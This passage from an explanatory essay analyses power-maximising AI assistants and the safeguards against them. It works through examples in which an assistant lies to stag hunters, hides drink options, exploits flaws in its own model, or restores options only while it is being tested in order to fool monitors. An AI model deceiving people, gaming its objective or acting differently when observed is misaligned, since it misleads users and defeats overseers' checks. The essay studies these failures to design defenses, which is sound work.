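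Following an unmanipulated request works in both versions because the system doesn't have to know how manipulation would change the request. But a system that maximises its expected result will do this only if it is uncertain enough about that change. For example, if manipulating the person and correctly reversing the shift were worth 1, the system would manipulate whenever it was more than 80% sure which way the request would shift, even if it was wrong.

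## Safeguards that reward accurate beliefs, limit optimisation and check from outside

A designer could let people's beliefs affect the score but reduce the assistant's reward when people believe something false. This would preserve the assistant's reasons to inform them. A designer could also limit how hard the assistant optimises the score, or have someone other than the assistant measure what people can do.

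### A penalty for false beliefs about other people

Heitzig and Potham suggest subtracting a penalty for the divergence between what people believe about each other's behaviour and what the human model predicts. The penalty would discourage lies about what others will do and encourage the assistant to share its predictions. Heitzig and Potham call it the Shannon divergence but give no formula, direction or weight. One natural reading is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

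D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log₂ (p(x) / q(x))

The order of p and q matters a lot in the stag hunt. Under the lie, each hunter is certain the other will hunt the stag, but the model predicts this only half the time.

- D(model‖belief) is infinite, because the hunters rule out something that the model expects to happen half the time.
- D(belief‖model) is 1 × log₂(1 / 0.5) = 1 bit.

Suppose the designer subtracts the divergence times a weight λ from each hunter's individual power. With the infinite version, any positive weight stops this lie. The lie raises individual power from 0.01 to 0.18 bits before the penalty, so with the other version it no longer raises the score once λ exceeds 0.17. If the hunters can tell each other what they want, which gives 0.16 bits without deceiving anyone, a weight of about 0.02 is enough for that conversation to score higher than the lie.

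But the assistant doesn't have to claim that a partner is certain. The table shows which announcement benefits the assistant most at each weight, using D(belief‖model) and assuming the hunters can't talk to each other.

| Weight λ | What the assistant tells both hunters | How often the other really joins in |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% |
| 0.17 | 76% | 48% |
| 1 | 52% | 44% |
| 10 | 42% | 41% |

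No finite weight on the penalty makes the exact truth the best announcement. For small exaggerations, the gain in power grows in proportion to the exaggeration, while the penalty grows with its square, so the gain exceeds the penalty when the exaggeration is small enough. This holds for both directions of the divergence. The direction that can become infinite rules out claims of certainty, but it gives a claim of 99% a penalty of only 2.3 bits. A large weight still helps because it makes the remaining exaggeration tiny.

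A weight that works in one situation may be much too small in another. In the game of cooperation and defection, the assistant could tell each person that the other is 39% likely to cooperate, just below the point at which people switch to defecting. Both would then be certain to cooperate. This makes D(belief‖model) infinite and D(model‖belief) 1.36 bits, whereas in the stag hunt D(model‖belief) is the infinite one. Stopping this lie takes a weight of about 3.1, compared with 0.13 for the stag hunt lie that the partner's choice is certain. Both weights use the finite direction for that game and the reward and parameters from Heitzig and Potham's 2025 grid experiment.

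### False beliefs that the penalty misses

The penalty does apply in some cases where the assistant stays silent. If a hunter wrongly believes that the other hunter joins in only 10% of the time, the assistant keeps losing reward until it corrects that belief. But it loses no reward by never mentioning the number 14 bus or by hiding 17 drinks, because neither gives anyone a false belief about another person's behaviour.

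The penalty also doesn't cover false beliefs about the physical world, such as those involving the flooded river path or the "out of order" signs on working buttons. The assistant could therefore replace a lie that the penalty covers with one that it doesn't. Suppose it tells both hunters, falsely, that one person can catch a stag alone, and tells each, truthfully, that the other hunts stags half the time. A hunter who wants a stag then hunts it as often as if they were sure of a partner. Individual power rises to the same 0.18 bits, and the penalty is zero.

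A designer could extend the penalty to beliefs about the physical world. The supplement to the 2025 paper sketches a version of the framework in which people form beliefs about the state of the world from what they have observed. The assistant would then have to estimate many more beliefs. Heitzig and Potham list people's beliefs about others as one place where "wishful thinking" could enter the model, so an assistant might shrink the penalty by misjudging what people believe instead of informing them.

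The penalty also compares beliefs with the assistant's model, which may be wrong. Suppose the model assumes that people want a stag half the time, but two hunters want one nine times out of ten and know this about each other. Each correctly expects the other to join in 84% of the time. The model predicts 49%, so their accurate belief diverges from it by 0.39 bits. With a penalty weight of 1, the assistant would do best by its own estimate if it persuaded them to lower their expectation to 52%. A hunter who wanted a stag would then have a 62% chance of getting one, down from 77%.

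### Binding commitments

The divergence penalty concerns beliefs about other people. For beliefs about the assistant itself, Heitzig and Potham rely on binding commitments, which rule out some of the assistant's future actions. Their Proposition 9 gives conditions under which an assistant gains from committing itself:

- There is one person, who is perfectly rational.
- The person gives some probability to every action that the assistant hasn't ruled out.
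- None of the person's possible goals depends on whether the assistant makes a commitment.
- The assistant can commit to any plan that specifies a definite action in every situation, and it always takes the highest-scoring action.

Under these conditions, the assistant can do no better than to commit to the plan it would have followed anyway. Its behaviour stays the same, so the person could act as before and do equally well. But they now know what the assistant will do, so they can also choose a better response if there is one. Therefore, neither their chance of attaining each goal nor the score can fall.

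An assistant that underestimates how well people choose may offer them no choice at all. The 2025 supplement also lets the robot with two buttons make a drink without waiting for anyone to press one. With β = 3, no habits and ζ = 2, the person has −1 bit if the robot responds to unlabelled buttons, 0 bits if it always makes tea unasked, and 0.86 bits if it labels the buttons and commits to following the labels. But if the robot believes that β is below about 0.88, it expects so many wrong presses that it makes tea unasked.

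The proposition doesn't prevent the lie to the hunters, because it covers only one perfectly rational person. The lie works only while the hunters don't know the assistant's policy, so an assistant that gains from lying has an incentive to leave that policy unstated. A designer who wants an assistant that can't lie in a stag hunt has to impose the commitment to honesty.

Commitments also have to be short enough for people to understand. Heitzig and Potham consider an assistant that can label each of a few buttons with a complete plan. It could sort the person's possible goals into one group per button and find the best plan for each group. People with unusual goals would then have to choose among plans designed mostly for other goals. A commitment makes their beliefs about those plans true, but they can't learn from it which plans the assistant left out.

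### Soft maximisation

As a guard against actions that only seem to empower people, Heitzig and Potham use a Boltzmann rule for the assistant too:

probability of action a ∝ 2^(βᵣ Q(a))

Here Q(a) is the long-term power, in bits, that the assistant expects after action a. βᵣ plays the same role for the assistant as β does for the person. The higher βᵣ is, the more reliably the assistant takes the best-scoring action.

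The table applies the rule to two earlier choices. In the first, the assistant either tells the hunters the true odds or promises them a partner. In the second, it underestimates the person's β and offers either 19 drinks or two. η is 1.1, as in the 2025 grid experiment, so each gain in bits is multiplied by 1.1.

| βᵣ | Lies to the hunters | Hides 17 drinks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 53% | 79% |
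| 5 (grid experiment) | 66% | 99.8% |
| 20 | 93% | Almost 100% |

The assistant becomes less useful as βᵣ falls, yet it still prefers the harmful action however small βᵣ is. The probabilities also depend on how the designer lists the actions. If βᵣ = 5 and the list includes ten ways to phrase the lie but only one way to phrase the truth, the assistant would lie 95% of the time.

Soft maximisation helps most when exploits are rare and raise Q only slightly. Suppose one action in 1,000 exploits an error in the model and the others all have the same Q. With βᵣ = 5, the assistant takes the exploit 3% of the time if it raises Q by 1 bit, 51% if by 2 bits, and 97% if by 3 bits. So the protection is weakest against the largest errors. Even a 3% chance matters if the choice recurs daily and the damage is permanent, because the assistant would have a 96% chance of doing the damage within 100 days.

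Randomness also creates risks. In an example from Heitzig and Potham's supplement, an assistant opens boxes of switches to give a person more control, but a few of the switches destroy the world. An assistant with a finite βᵣ sometimes flips such a switch by mistake. If it allows for these mistakes when planning, it stops opening boxes once the risk is too high. With a smaller βᵣ, it plans to stop earlier but is more likely to open another box by accident. Heitzig and Potham suggest that the assistant could plan as if it made many mistakes, then act with a larger βᵣ so that it makes fewer.

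Another way to limit optimisation is to give the assistant a different task and use power only as a constraint. In Heitzig and Potham's version, an action is permissible only if it isn't expected to reduce people's combined power in the long run. The assistant gains nothing by raising power above that limit, so it has less reason to lie to the hunters. But it could still use a lie to offset power lost through its task. If the task took 0.1 bits of power from each hunter, the 0.17 bits from the lie would keep the assistant within the limit. Heitzig and Potham also point out that such a constraint can be impossible to satisfy, as when people are about to lose power whatever the assistant does.

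### Testing people on options the assistant doesn't show

All of these safeguards still use the assistant's model. An outside tester can avoid relying on that model by naming drinks at random from the original panel's wiring. If the assistant has hidden 17 of the 19 drinks, a single pick has an 89% chance of being a hidden one. If it has hidden only one, the tester needs 56 picks for a 95% chance of finding it.

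When someone fails, the tester can tell them where the drink should be and let them try again. If they now succeed, the drink was available but they hadn't noticed it. If they still can't get it, the assistant may have removed it, or they may find the panel hard to use. A sign is enough to fix the first problem, but not the other two.

The test reveals the option to the person, as a question about the number 14 bus would, so a tester can measure only once whether they already knew about it. The tester could test a random sample of people and use the results to estimate what everyone else knows. Tests should also happen during ordinary use, because an assistant that could recognise a test might restore the full panel until it was over.

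Heitzig and Potham call for thorough, independent red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make the system fail. They want it to cover the whole system, including how developers train the assistant's model of the world, how detailed that model is and which goals the developers list. A red team could add "anything to eat" to the hunters' goals, raise the assumed β at the drinks panel, or add the labels to the description of the situation. Each of these changes reverses or removes one of the gains in the earlier examples. If a small change in an assumption reverses the assistant's choice, people should check that assumption before relying on the choice. The red team should be independent because developers who forgot a goal when building the assistant will probably forget it when testing too.

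### Comparing success with chance

Operators could also monitor an assistant through its logs. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues derive a satisfaction floor, a lower limit on goal revelation that uses two averages:

- P is how often people attain the goal they are pursuing.
- K is how many of the N possible goals a course of events satisfies on average, whether or not anyone was pursuing them.

If the goal had nothing to do with what happened, it would be satisfied with probability K/N. The theorem says that

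goal revelation ≥ P log₂ (P / (K/N)) + (1 − P) log₂ ((1 − P) / (1 − K/N))

The right-hand side is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the success rate and the chance rate. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove the theorem by starting with goal revelation, which is also a divergence. It compares how goals and events occur together with how they would occur if they were unrelated. They then discard everything about the events except whether the pursued goal was satisfied. Discarding information can't increase a divergence, so the result is a lower limit on goal revelation.

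Unlike the floor from individual power, this one allows goals to overlap. On the four-button panel, P is 0.91 and K/N is 0.25, so the floor is 1.42 bits. This equals the full goal revelation for someone who wants each drink equally often. Listing each drink under 14 names inflates individual power but doesn't change this floor, because K and N both become 14 times as large.

Like goal revelation, the floor can stay above zero when people don't get what they want. On the panel with every button rewired, P is 0.03, but the floor is 0.27 bits because people fail more often than they would by chance. An operator should therefore check that P is above K/N, and preferably report both numbers. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also warn against using the floor as a reward, since an assistant rewarded for a measurement has a reason to corrupt it.

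To calculate P, the operator has to know what each person was pursuing. Hidden options make this harder. Suppose the assistant cuts the menu from 19 drinks to two for someone with β = 3.

| Menu and what people pursue | Success rate | Satisfaction floor |
|---|---|---|
| 19 drinks, all wanted equally often | 53% | 1.28 bits |
| Two drinks, all 19 still wanted equally often | 10% | 0.03 bits |
| Two drinks, only those two wanted | 95% | 0.72 bits |

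The floor shows the loss if people keep asking for all 19 drinks. If they ask only for the drinks they see, the success rate rises from 53% to 95%. The correct floor falls to 0.72 bits, but mainly because there are only two goals left to tell apart, and an operator might not see the drop as a warning.

An operator who keeps using the old list would get an even more misleading answer. With a chance rate of 1/19, the formula gives 3.77 bits, almost three times the original value, so the monitor would report a large improvement even though the assistant had removed most of the menu. Someone who wants one of two drinks can't reveal more than 1 bit. The formula gives too high a value because the theorem assumes that all N goals are equally likely, and people no longer pursue 17 of them.

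### Why logs and surveys can miss hidden options

People don't pursue or miss an option they never noticed. A new customer who sees two drinks may choose tea, get it and say they are completely satisfied, and the log will contain no failed attempt to get juice. Someone who used the old panel could complain, but as new customers replace old ones, fewer people would remember the other drinks.

People may stop wanting an option they know about if they can't have it. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of a fox that decides the grapes it can't reach are sour, Jon Elster calls this adaptive preference formation, in which people's wants adjust to what is possible without their deciding to change them. A person who can't get juice for a year might sincerely say that they don't care for it. In *Development as Freedom* (1999), Amartya Sen makes the related argument that people living in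 persistent deprivation may scale their desires down to what seems feasible, so their reported satisfaction can hide how little they are able to do.

A person's wishes can change without harm. They might have discovered that they prefer tea, or sensibly stopped thinking about something they can't have. A survey can't easily distinguish harmless changes from harmful ones, because the person would give the same answer in each case. Putting juice back on the panel for a month and telling people about it would give better evidence. If many started buying it, their earlier lack of interest would be a poor reason to leave it out.

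Individual power counts every listed goal, so being able to get juice still counts just as much if a person stops wanting it. Surveys and approval ratings lack this advantage because they measure only people's current wishes. They are still useful for finding problems that people notice, such as a button that serves the wrong drink.

### How each safeguard affects the three routes

In this table, "blocks" means a safeguard removes the assistant's gain in the earlier examples. "Weakens" means the safeguard reduces the gain, covers only some cases or helps people discover the problem.

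| Safeguard | Making people act randomly | Hiding options | Changing beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring with the assistant's knowledge | Blocks | Blocks | Weakens |
| Frozen human model | Blocks | Leaves open | Blocks if the original beliefs are frozen too |
| Path-specific objective | Blocks | Leaves open | Blocks if it covers everyone's beliefs |
| Learning that the assistant can't steer | Leaves open | Weakens | Leaves open |
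| Honest predictor | Leaves open | Weakens | Leaves open |
| Uncertainty about what manipulation does | Leaves open | Leaves open | Weakens |
| Divergence penalty | Leaves open | Leaves open | Weakens |
| Binding commitments | Leaves open | Leaves open | Weakens |
| Soft maximisation | Weakens | Weakens | Weakens |
| Power as a constraint | Weakens | Weakens | Weakens |
| Tests on options the assistant doesn't show | Weakens | Weakens | Weakens |
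| Independent red-teaming | Weakens | Weakens | Weakens |
| Satisfaction floor | Weakens | Weakens if people still pursue the hidden options | Weakens for lies that reduce success |
| Surveys and feedback | Weakens | Leaves open | Weakens once people discover the lie |
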